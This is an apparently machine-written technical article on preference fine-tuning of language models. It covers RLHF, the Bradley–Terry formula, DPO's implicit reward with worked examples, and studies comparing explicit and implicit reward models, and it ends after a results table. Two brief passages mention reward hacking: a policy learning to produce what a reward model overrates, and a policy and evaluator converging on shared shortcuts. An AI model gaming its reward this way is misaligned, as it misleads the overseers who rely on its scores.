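# Static and dynamic reward signals in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

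## Preference fine-tuning and what makes a reward signal static or dynamic

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two or more answers people prefer. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Predicting the next word of a web page is different from doing what a user asks, and models with pretraining alone often make up facts, produce toxic text or ignore the instruction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models on human preferences to close this gap. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The general method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025),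 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as an important tool for deploying the latest machine-learning systems.

Every version of preference fine-tuning needs a reward, a signal that marks some answers as better than others. The reward is usually called "static" if developers fix it before training starts and "dynamic" if they let some part of it change during training. These terms cover several quite different arrangements, and distinguishing those arrangements requires a few definitions and two formulas.

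### From choices to scores

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and write π(y | x) for the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The training data are *preference pairs*, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one that a judge has marked as chosen and one marked as rejected.

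Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried something like asking people for a score out of ten early on, but found that people struggled to give consistent absolute numbers. Comparisons were easier, and in synthetic tests they were almost as useful as scores.

To get from comparisons back to scores, the field relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

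P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose answer A has a reward of 2.0 and answer B a reward of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the probability that a labeller picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%. Equal rewards give 50%. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a reward has meaning only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

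Developers train a *reward model*, a separate model that gives each answer a score, by using the formula in reverse. They start with the recorded choices and adjust the model to make those choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimise −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. In the example above, a labeller who picks A adds 0.20 to the loss. A labeller who picks B adds 1.70, and training on that choice moves the two scores closer together.

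Because the formula uses probabilities, it can accommodate a fair amount of disagreement between judges, which is common. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The formula handles other features of human preferences less well. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, lists several: preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, can be circular, and have many dimensions that the method reduces to one number. Drift matters most for the distinction between static and dynamic signals, because a score that developers fitted to last year's choices does not reflect any change in preferences since then.

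### Reward minus a penalty for straying

Once there is a reward, the obvious thing would be to push the policy towards whatever scores highest. That goes wrong, because a reward model is only reliable on answers that resemble the ones it learned from. So the standard objective adds a price for leaving the reference model behind:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over answers that the policy generates. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. If the policy gives an answer ten times the probability that the reference model does, the log ratio is about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, so a reward of 2.0 is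 reduced to 1.77.

Ziegler and colleagues gave two practical reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy within the range of answers where the reward model is valid, and it keeps the text coherent and on topic, which their labellers were not judging. The KL term is an average over the current policy's own answers, so measuring it requires sampling new answers as the policy changes. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) treats this as a key difference between *online* methods, which score answers the current policy has just produced, and *offline* methods, which use answers collected beforehand.

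### The classic pipeline

InstructGPT shows how the pieces fit together. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and first had them write model answers, which served to fine-tune GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts and gave the team a reasonable starting policy. Preference training proper then went as follows:

1. The labellers ranked several of the models' answers to each prompt, which yields preference pairs. This set covered about 33,000 prompts.
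2. The team trained a reward model to predict which answer the labellers would prefer.
3. The policy answered prompts from a third set, about 31,000 of them with no human labels at all. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning shifted the policy towards the better-scoring ones.

The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) covers three terms that are common in accounts of this pipeline and its successors. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that InstructGPT used. It clips each update to keep the policy from changing too much at once. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it does not need an extra network trained to predict the expected reward. A language-model judge is a capable general model prompted to score or compare answers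 in place of a human.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. The reward is implicit in how much more likely an answer is under the policy than under the reference model. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, points out that DPO pursues the same objective as the classic pipeline "with literally the same data".

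### Four questions behind two words

Papers differ on whether the classic pipeline is static or dynamic. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, calls the dataset static, meaning that DPO sees only stored answers. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) classes traditional RLHF as static because the reward model is fixed, even though the policy generates new answers throughout. Wu describes learning from rewards in general, including DPO, as a move from "static data" to "dynamic feedback". Reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model is therefore static by *Elo-Evolve*'s definition and dynamic by Wu's. Both are correct because they describe different parts of the system.

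It helps to ask four separate questions.

1. Does the current policy produce the answers being scored?
2. Does anyone update the scorer with new judgements?
3. Does the scorer consult outside sources?
4. If it does, are those sources live or a saved copy?

Offline DPO trains on answers collected beforehand, which may come from an entirely different model. As *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes, the DPO loss does not depend on how the answers were generated, which is part of its appeal. PPO and GRPO train on fresh answers sampled from the current policy. DPO can do this too, so the choice of algorithm does not always determine where the answers come from. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that, at every step, samples several answers from the current policy, scores them with a reward model, and applies the DPO loss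 with the best answer as chosen and the worst as rejected.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, compared offline and online DPO using the same reward model. In the offline run, the reward model labelled the pairs once, before training. In the online run, it scored 16 new answers at a time from the changing policy. The offline run climbed to about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while the online run stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and was much noisier. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. That is plausible, but the two curves alone can't establish it, and Lambert reports that several other comparisons put online reinforcement learning slightly ahead of DPO. The experiment does show that scoring new answers during training, rather than labelling pairs once beforehand,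 can change the outcome even when the reward model's weights are identical.

Ziegler and colleagues ran the cleanest early test of whether it helps to keep collecting human judgements during training. They called their two conditions "online" and "offline", but PPO sampled from the current policy in both, and only the labels differed. In the offline condition, they trained the reward model once, on human judgements of the original model's answers. In the online condition, they kept collecting judgements of the policy's latest answers and retrained the reward model 19 more times. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the online policy 71% of the time. For simple style tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, collecting new judgements made no difference. The 71% is a rough figure because the team had no estimate of how much results vary between training runs.

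Labels need renewing because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the answers a scorer learned from and the ones it now has to score. *EvoRS* (2026) describes this shift as a loop in which the reward shapes each update to the policy, and the updated policy then produces a different mix of answers to score. More training on old answers does not fix this. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) took a model that writes scoring criteria and compared further training on the current policy's answers with further training on the earlier policy's answers. Training on current answers gave larger gains, while training on the earlier ones could make the scorer worse.

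Some authors would reserve the word "dynamic" for this kind of updating. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) calls a signal static if designers fix it in advance, "however much knowledge it encodes". On this view, a fixed rule stays static when it is applied to new inputs, and RLHF becomes dynamic only when developers gather preferences repeatedly, retrain the reward model as the policy changes, or let the policy and evaluator develop together.

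A scorer may also check an answer against material outside its own weights, which produces a *grounded reward*. Wu's list of reward sources includes knowledge bases, Wikipedia, and tools such as program compilers. Retraining the scorer does not replace this outside check. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other without external grounding can both settle on the same shortcuts.

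Suppose a reward model has frozen weights and a search tool. If the tool searches a copy of the web saved in January, the model will score an answer against the same evidence in June, so two training runs are easy to compare. If the tool searches the live web, the score for an answer about this week's election can change overnight even though the model hasn't changed. Under Bahrpeyma's definition, the model with live search is still a fixed rule with a changing input, but the changing input is what makes it useful for a user who wants current facts.

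| Set-up | Current policy produces the answers? | Scorer gets new judgements? | Consults outside sources? | Live or saved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | No | No | Does not apply |
| Reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model | Yes | No | No | Does not apply |
| Training with periodically renewed labels | Yes, at least in each new round | Yes | Not by itself | Does not apply |
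| Scorer with search | Either | Only if someone retrains it | Yes | Either |

The third row includes "not by itself" because a human labeller may well look something up before choosing. Outside information then enters through the label and is not updated after the day of labelling.

### A separate reward model can be just as fixed

In the first two rows, DPO and RLHF both derive their reward signal from a fixed set of preference pairs, so the table doesn't support a contrast between a frozen signal in DPO and a responsive one in RLHF. Developers fit an ordinary reward model to a set of pairs and then leave its weights unchanged. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard version as using static preference data to produce a fixed signal for every kind of prompt, from creative writing to factual questions. DPO's implicit reward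 does change during training, since it depends on the policy's weights, but all of that change comes from the same stored pairs. A reward model's scores change in the same way during its own training.

Suppose that in March labellers prefer an answer that gives a tax threshold as 12,000, and in April the government raises the threshold. In May, a reward model that learned this preference will still favour 12,000, and so will a policy that learned it through DPO. The reward model has a wider reach because it can apply the outdated preference to thousands of answers that no labeller has seen, but its information is no newer than the policy's.

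A separate reward model is convenient because developers can retrain it, replace it or, as Wu notes, reuse it on other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they could repeat InstructGPT's labelling and policy-training steps continuously, collecting new comparisons on the best current policy each time, but most of their comparisons came from the initial supervised models. Developers can also use new labels without a separate reward model, by running DPO in rounds with new answers and new judgements in each. This takes in more new information than running PPO against a reward model that developers haven't updated since the first batch of labels.

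## The reward that direct preference optimisation stores in a model's weights

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO's implicit reward from the standard objective of reward minus a KL penalty.

### From the best policy back to the reward

Suppose the reward r(x, y) is already known. There is then an exact formula for the policy that maximises the objective:

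π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula takes the reference model's probability for an answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert gives the proof line by line. Flipping the sign of the objective and dividing by β turns it into the KL divergence between the policy and the right-hand side of the formula, minus log Z(x), which the policy can't affect. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the right-hand side of the formula.

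In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%, the rewards are 0 for A and 0.2 for B, and β is 0.1. The rewards multiply B's 0.2 by e², giving about 1.48, and leave A's 0.8 unchanged. Dividing both by their sum, 2.28, gives B a probability of about 65% and A about 35%.

For a real language model the formula is useless as it stands, because Z(x) runs over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues therefore took logarithms and solved for the reward:

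r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers. It cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards. In the two-answer example, the first term is 0.118 for B and −0.082 for A. Neither value equals the original reward, but the difference between them is still 0.2.

Last, they put the policy in training in place of the unknown best policy and fitted it to the recorded choices, just as one would fit a reward model:

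loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − β log( π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) )

Each β log(π / π_ref) term is an *implicit reward*, and the difference between the two is the margin. Minimising this loss requires no sampling or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues proved that any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry formula can be written as β log(π / π_ref), up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so in theory DPO loses nothing by dropping the reward model.

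### One pair, worked through

The probability of a whole answer is tiny, so developers work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). Here is one pair with β = 0.1:

| Answer | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy after some training | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −38 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |
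| Rejected | −35 | −37 | 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 |

Before training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so both rewards are zero, the predicted chance that a judge picks the chosen answer is 50%, and the loss is 0.693. After training, the margin between the two rewards is 0.4, the predicted chance is about 60%, and the loss is about 0.513.

The reference model made the rejected answer about 148 times (e⁵) as probable as the chosen answer, and the policy still makes it about 2.7 times (e¹) as probable. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but sampling from the policy would produce the rejected answer more often than the chosen one.

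Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, separated these two measures and found that the difference matters in practice. In the example, the ranking flips only once the margin passes 0.5, which is β times the original gap of five. If 60% of judges prefer the chosen answer, perfect DPO training stops at a margin of 0.41, so the ranking doesn't flip. If 70% do, the margin reaches 0.85 and it does. The real models the team tested fell far short of what perfect training would allow. On one validation set, Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, gave the preferred answer the higher probability only 42% of the time, against 99% for perfect training at a typical β. Part of the shortfall comes from length, since preferred answers tend to be longer and longer texts have lower probabilities, but adjusting for length raised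 the figure only to 54%. The team doesn't recommend this ranking as a measure of a model's quality, but it does show that a model can have a well-ordered implicit reward and still give higher probability to the answers people rejected.

A very different policy can produce the same loss. Suppose the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen from −40 to −41 and the rejected answer's from −35 to −40. The implicit rewards would be −0.1 and −0.5, so the margin would again be 0.4, even though both answers had become less likely. According to Lambert, a core problem with DPO is that training often lowers the probability of both answers and lowers the rejected one's further. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which no labeller compared. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, warn that ordering pairs correctly by implicit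 reward does not show that the policy writes better answers.

### What can enter the reward

The loss has few inputs, so it is possible to list what the reward can take in.

| Information | Does it enter? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Text of both answers | Yes | Through the probability of every token |
| Which answer the judge preferred | Yes | It decides which reward has the minus sign |
| The reference model's prior | Yes | It is the baseline for both ratios |
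| How often judges compared each pair | Yes | More comparisons carry more weight |
| How strongly a judge preferred the answer | No | Only a split among several judges hints at it |
| Why the judge preferred it | No | The label has no room for a reason |
| When the judge chose | No | Old and new labels count equally |
| A later correction | No | It needs a new pair and more training |

A labeller may reject a well-written medical answer because of one wrong dose. The label covers the whole answer, so DPO lowers the probability of the correct sentences along with that of the dose. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in long chains of reasoning, where one mistake counts against every step. Adding a pair of answers that differ only in the dose would isolate the error, but someone has to write that pair. *GAW-PO* (2026) instead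 proposes giving the tokens of an answer different weights in the loss.

The reward that DPO stores depends on how often judges compared each pair of answers. If the policy could represent any distribution over answers, more comparisons would only make the estimate of the reward more precise. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that Rafailov's derivation assumes such a policy, whereas a real model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer. DPO therefore settles on the closest reward that the model can express, and which reward is closest depends on which pairs judges compared most.

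Gopalan and colleagues built a small example in which DPO can lower the average true reward, even with unlimited labels that fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter, which can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's. If most of the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the first answer's probability and so lowers that of the second, the best answer. A language model has billions of parameters and is much less constrained, so the example proves that this failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

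The stored reward can't represent some patterns of preference, however large the model is. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. To match these results, A would have to score 0.41 above B, B 0.41 above C, and C 0.41 above A, which is impossible. Wills and colleagues show that scores can also fail to fit preferences that form a consistent ranking. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the scores imply that A beats C 69% of the time. If judges choose A over C 90% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results. This limit comes from giving each answer a single number, so an ordinary separate reward model has it too.

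### Dates and corrections

The DPO loss does not include the date of each label because the method assumes that preferences do not change. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) observe in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that a real change of preference therefore looks like labelling noise to DPO. If 300 labels from March favour an answer with the old tax threshold, and 100 labels on the same pair from April favour the answer with the new one, the best fit to all 400 is a 75% preference for the outdated answer.

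Son and colleagues add the missing information by requiring a timestamp on every pair. Their version of the loss, NS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by γ raised to the power of the pair's age, where γ is between 0 and 1. With one time step per day and γ at 0.95, a label that is 30 days older than the newest ones has about 21% of their weight. The 300 March labels then count as about 64, so the 100 April labels outweigh them, and the fitted preference for the new threshold is about 61%. However, the discount depends only on age, so it also reduces the weight of old labels that are still right.

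Even with timestamps, the model can learn the new threshold only from new labels. DPO spreads a preference across the model's weights, so a developer cannot look up an entry for "tax threshold" and edit it. To correct the preference, someone has to write or collect pairs in which the chosen answer has the new figure, then train the model again.

The size of the first updates in that training depends on the reference model. If developers keep the original one, the policy starts with a margin of 1.10 in favour of the outdated answer. The new pair then begins with a loss of 1.39, twice the 0.693 of a fresh pair, and the first updates are larger. If they instead use the DPO-trained model as the new reference, every implicit reward returns to zero and the pair starts at 0.693 like any other. The policy's probabilities still reflect the old preference, but it now counts as part of the prior.

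### How static is it?

In offline DPO, "static" describes the labels well but the reward rather poorly. Gopalan and colleagues note that the implicit reward is zero for every answer before training begins. Each training step then changes weights that the model uses for many prompts, so it can change the implicit reward even for answers that are not in the data.

The size of each step also changes. Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO scales its update on each pair by the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong choice. In the worked example, this factor falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.40 once the margin reaches 0.4. They call it a "dynamic, per-example importance weight" and found that the model could degenerate without it.

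The reference model, like the labels, usually stays fixed. Lambert points out that developers can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset before training and store them, which halves peak memory use. Xiao and colleagues describe an exception, TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training, either by blending in the policy's weights or by replacing it at intervals. An answer's implicit reward can then change because the reference model has changed, without any new outside judgement.

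Once training ends, the reward can be read out and used. This takes both models, because the score is a comparison of their probabilities, so someone who has only the finished policy can't compute it. Rafailov and colleagues had asked whether a DPO policy could usefully label new answers for its own training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, tried it with a method they call DICE:

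1. The DPO-trained model writes several new answers to each prompt.
2. The implicit reward scores them, and the best and worst become a new preference pair.
3. Another round of DPO trains on these pairs, with the previous policy as the reference model.

DICE raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.02 percentage points for a model based on Zephyr and by 9.35 for one based on Llama 3. In this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of rival answers. No person or outside model had judged the new training answers, so the gain came from applying the stored preferences to new text.

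The stored faults came along with the preferences. Left alone, the implicit reward picked winners that were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. The team subtracted a small penalty per character, which brought the average difference to −21. They also mixed some of the original preference pairs into each round, because the implicit reward is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement and relying on it alone could erase what the model had learned earlier. (How accurate that stand-in is on unfamiliar answers is a question for the comparison with separate reward models.)

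DICE is dynamic in that it scores new answers with a reward that changes from round to round. But if the tax threshold has changed since the last human label, DICE receives no information about the change.

### Where the reference model is already right

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that the rearrangement DPO relies on has a drawback of its own. They consider a broad family of losses that includes DPO and IPO (identity preference optimisation), a well-known variant that replaces DPO's logistic curve with a squared error. All of these losses depend on the policy only through how far it has moved from the reference model on each pair.

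Hu and colleagues then prove that no loss in this family can both improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor and leave it unchanged on prompts where the reference model is already ideal. Suppose there is one prompt of each kind, and judges split 70 to 30 on both. The loss depends only on this split and on the distance moved from the reference model, so the same distance is best for both prompts. That distance must be greater than zero for the policy to improve on the first prompt, so the policy also moves away from the ideal on the second.

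DPO can greatly change a model's output probabilities even when the reference model already matches the judges' preferences. Suppose the judges prefer one answer to another by 7 to 3, and the reference model produces the two answers in the same ratio. With β at 0.1, perfect DPO training multiplies that ratio by (7/3)¹⁰, which brings it to about 11,000 to 1.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the policy is for. Hu and colleagues define the ideal policy as one that gives answers in proportion to people's preferences. That makes sense for poems or gift ideas, where near-ties should produce variety, but much less sense for factual questions. If 70% of judges recognise the correct answer, a model that gives the wrong one 30% of the time is far from ideal, and 11,000 to 1 looks like an improvement. The standard RLHF objective has the same exact solution, so this objection also applies to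 the classic pipeline.

Their other complaint is that lowering β moves a DPO policy towards giving the single most popular answer every time, whereas a developer might expect a gradual move from the reference model towards people's preferences. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss in the family can end at a policy that gives answers in proportion to those preferences. In a test with three answers whose ideal probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%, DPO and IPO put almost all the probability on the first when β was tiny.

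β constrains the policy even less when a dataset has only one pair per prompt and one label per pair, as many do. The recorded preference is then 100%, which no finite margin can match, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Hu and colleagues show that the exact minimum then doesn't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β. In practice, the policy stays near its starting point because developers stop training early and take small steps. β still matters in such runs. In the *GAW-PO* experiments, standard DPO did best with β at about 0.02, below the common setting of 0.1, and got sharply worse at lower values.

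Hu and colleagues propose an alternative, EXPO (explicit preference optimisation), which has no implicit reward. One version works directly with p, the policy's probability of the chosen answer divided by its probability of either answer in the pair:

loss = ( p − [ λ · p_ref + (1 − λ) ] )²

Here p_ref is the same fraction for the reference model, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the reference model. Averaged over many labels, the best p is a weighted average of the reference model's fraction and the share of judges who prefer the answer. If both are 70%, the average is 70% for every λ, so a policy that already matches the judges' preferences stays unchanged. If the reference model's fraction is 40% instead and λ is 0.2, the average is 64%. A second version adds two terms, one that matches the judges' preferences and one that penalises departures from the reference model, and has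 the same two properties.

On AlpacaEval 2, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, EXPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 20.32%, against 16.71% for DPO and 13.31% for IPO. Without the adjustment, EXPO and DPO were nearly equal, at 14.64% and 14.62%. EXPO's advantage over DPO therefore depends on the length adjustment. The result is also only modest evidence for the theory, because the benchmark doesn't test whether EXPO preserved answers that were already good. EXPO learns from the same stored pairs as DPO, so it changes how the policy uses the labels without making them newer or better informed.

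Several studies have found that training on the policy's own new answers works better than offline training, but Hu and colleagues argue that offline losses are still worth improving. They point out that those studies mostly used DPO and its close relatives, and that an offline method without DPO's faults might close the gap. That is possible, but their experiments compare EXPO only with other offline methods. They argue more convincingly that a flaw in DPO's loss also matters for online training, because many researchers who favour online training still use that loss on the new answers. Offline training is also simpler, which suits prototypes and small budgets. Lambert reports that developers of leading models still use DPO and its relatives extensively because they can quickly try out changes to the training data, and the data often matter far more than the algorithm.

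## How a separate reward model differs from the stored reward

DICE used a DPO-trained model's implicit reward to label new answers for the next round of training. A developer could instead train an explicit reward model on the preference pairs used for DPO and label the answers with that. Both scorers can start from the same model and use the same Bradley–Terry loss. They then differ only in how they turn the language model's internal calculations into a score, but that difference matters a good deal for answers that don't resemble the training data.

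### One score at the end or a sum over tokens

At each position in a text, a language model computes a *hidden representation*, a list of numbers that encodes the text so far. To predict the next token, the model multiplies this list by the unembedding matrix, a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, and the model then converts the scores into probabilities.

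An explicit reward model replaces the table with a *linear head*, a single row of weights. It takes the hidden representation at the end of the answer, multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results:

explicit reward = u · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the hidden representation of the prompt and the whole answer, and u is the linear head.

The implicit reward keeps the table and works with probabilities. As *Se-DPO* (2026) notes, its log ratio splits into one term per token:

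implicit reward = β log( π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) + β log( π(y₂ | x, y₁) / π_ref(y₂ | x, y₁) ) + …

If the policy makes each of ten tokens 5% more likely than the reference model does, and β is 0.1, each token adds about 0.005 to the implicit reward, for a total of about 0.05. Raising an answer's implicit reward requires making its exact tokens more probable, but an explicit reward model can raise an answer's score without making any text more probable.

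### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two scorers in 35 experiments with three open models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. In most experiments, they trained both scorers on one of three preference datasets: conversations that users had judged on the Chatbot Arena website, human judgements of conversations with Anthropic's Claude (HH-RLHF), or GPT-4's judgements of answers from many models (UltraFeedback). They then measured how often each scorer gave the chosen answer the higher score, which would be 50% by guessing, on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other datasets.

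The explicit reward model and the implicit reward performed similarly on held-out pairs from the same dataset, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the comparisons. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. Under distribution shift, the implicit reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate at worst.

A poor fit to the training data doesn't explain this. When the team trained Gemma-7B on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward did better than the separate reward model on familiar data (75.3% against 71.7%) but worse on unfamiliar data (66.3% against 68.3%).

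The team also ran two tests that each changed one thing. In the first, they trained the scorers on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. In the second, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 judged. The explicit model did better in both. The second test is closer to DICE, where the scorer judges answers from a policy that keeps changing.

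Lin and colleagues also tested whether the more accurate scorer produces a better policy. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO, then ran two more rounds on pairs that each scorer picked from eight new answers to each prompt. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 10.09% after the first DPO run. The two extra rounds raised it to 13.86% with the explicit model and 11.13% with the implicit reward. The size of this difference is uncertain because the experiment used one small model and the team did not estimate how much win rates vary between runs.

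### Why wording matters more to the implicit reward

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by working out how a single training step on one preference pair changes the score of an answer that isn't in the data. To keep the mathematics manageable, they froze the hidden representations and trained only the last layer, which is the linear head in the explicit model and the unembedding matrix in the implicit one.

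Suppose the prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, the chosen answer is "yes" and the rejected answer is "no". The words "certainly" and "nope" never appear in training. The reference model gives "yes" a probability of 40%, "certainly" 30%, "no" 20% and "nope" 10%.

A DPO step raises the raw score of "yes" and lowers the raw score of "no" by the same amount, leaving the raw scores of "certainly" and "nope" unchanged. But the four probabilities must add up to one, so when "yes" gains more probability than "no" loses, "certainly" and "nope" become less likely. The table shows what happens if the raw scores of "yes" and "no" each move by one unit, with β at 0.1. The last column shows how an explicit reward model's scores might move, on a scale where "yes" gains 1.

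| Answer | Role in training | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | Chosen | 40% | 70% | 0.055 | +1.0 |
| certainly | Absent | 30% | 19% | −0.045 | +0.9 |
| no | Rejected | 20% | 5% | −0.145 | −1.0 |
| nope | Absent | 10% | 6% | −0.045 | −0.9 |

The implicit reward of "certainly" has gone down, although the word means the same as the chosen answer. It exactly equals the implicit reward of "nope", so the scorer does not distinguish between the two words.

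In the explicit model, the change in a new answer's reward is proportional to

h(new) · ( h(chosen) − h(rejected) )

which is positive if the new answer's hidden representation lines up better with that of "yes" than with that of "no". Pretrained models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar representations. If "yes" is (1, 0), "no" is (−1, 0) and "certainly" is (0.9, 0.4), then "certainly" gets 90% of the increase that "yes" gets, even though no labeller ever compared it with anything.

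The corresponding formula for the implicit reward compares every token of the new answer with every token of the two training answers. Each comparison has a coefficient:

ρ = [1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0] − (probability of the new token in the old token's place) − (probability of the old token in the new token's place) + (overlap between the two sets of next-token probabilities)

In the example, the overlap is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.30. The coefficient for "yes" compared with itself is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5, which raises its reward. For "certainly" compared with "yes", it is 0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.4, which lowers the reward of "certainly". Subtracting the coefficient for "certainly" compared with the rejected answer, −0.2, leaves −0.2, and the same calculation for "nope" also gives −0.2. The coefficient is most likely to be negative when each token could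 naturally replace the other, as synonyms usually can.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers and frozen representations, the implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on words that weren't in the training data, however long training goes on. The explicit reward model can rank those words correctly if the hidden representations separate good answers from bad ones. The proof assumes that both reward models fit the training pairs perfectly, so this failure differs from the one Gopalan and colleagues found in DPO, which arises when the policy can't express the reward implied by the labels.

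Real answers are longer than one token, and developers normally train the whole model. The team tested a version of the example under those conditions, with four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The chosen answers were sentences such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones were sentences such as "My judgement: no". The reworded test answers replaced "yes" and "no" with "certainly", "absolutely", "not really" and "nope". The explicit model and the implicit reward both had perfect accuracy on the original sentences. On the reworded ones, the explicit model was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

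That 2% is much worse than the 50% in the proof, because the scorer still distinguishes agreement from disagreement but reverses them. The formula for longer answers allows this because negative coefficients can lower the score of a reworded chosen answer more than the score of a reworded rejected one. The experiment is deliberately extreme, with only four chosen and four rejected sentences, so it shows that the mechanism is real but provides little evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary data.

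### Paraphrases, translations and a change of subject

For ordinary data, Razin and colleagues used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model three times as each kind of scorer. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish, which changed the tokens but kept the meaning. To test a change of subject, they used mathematics and code pairs from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, and a set of mathematics solutions called RewardMATH.

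| Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

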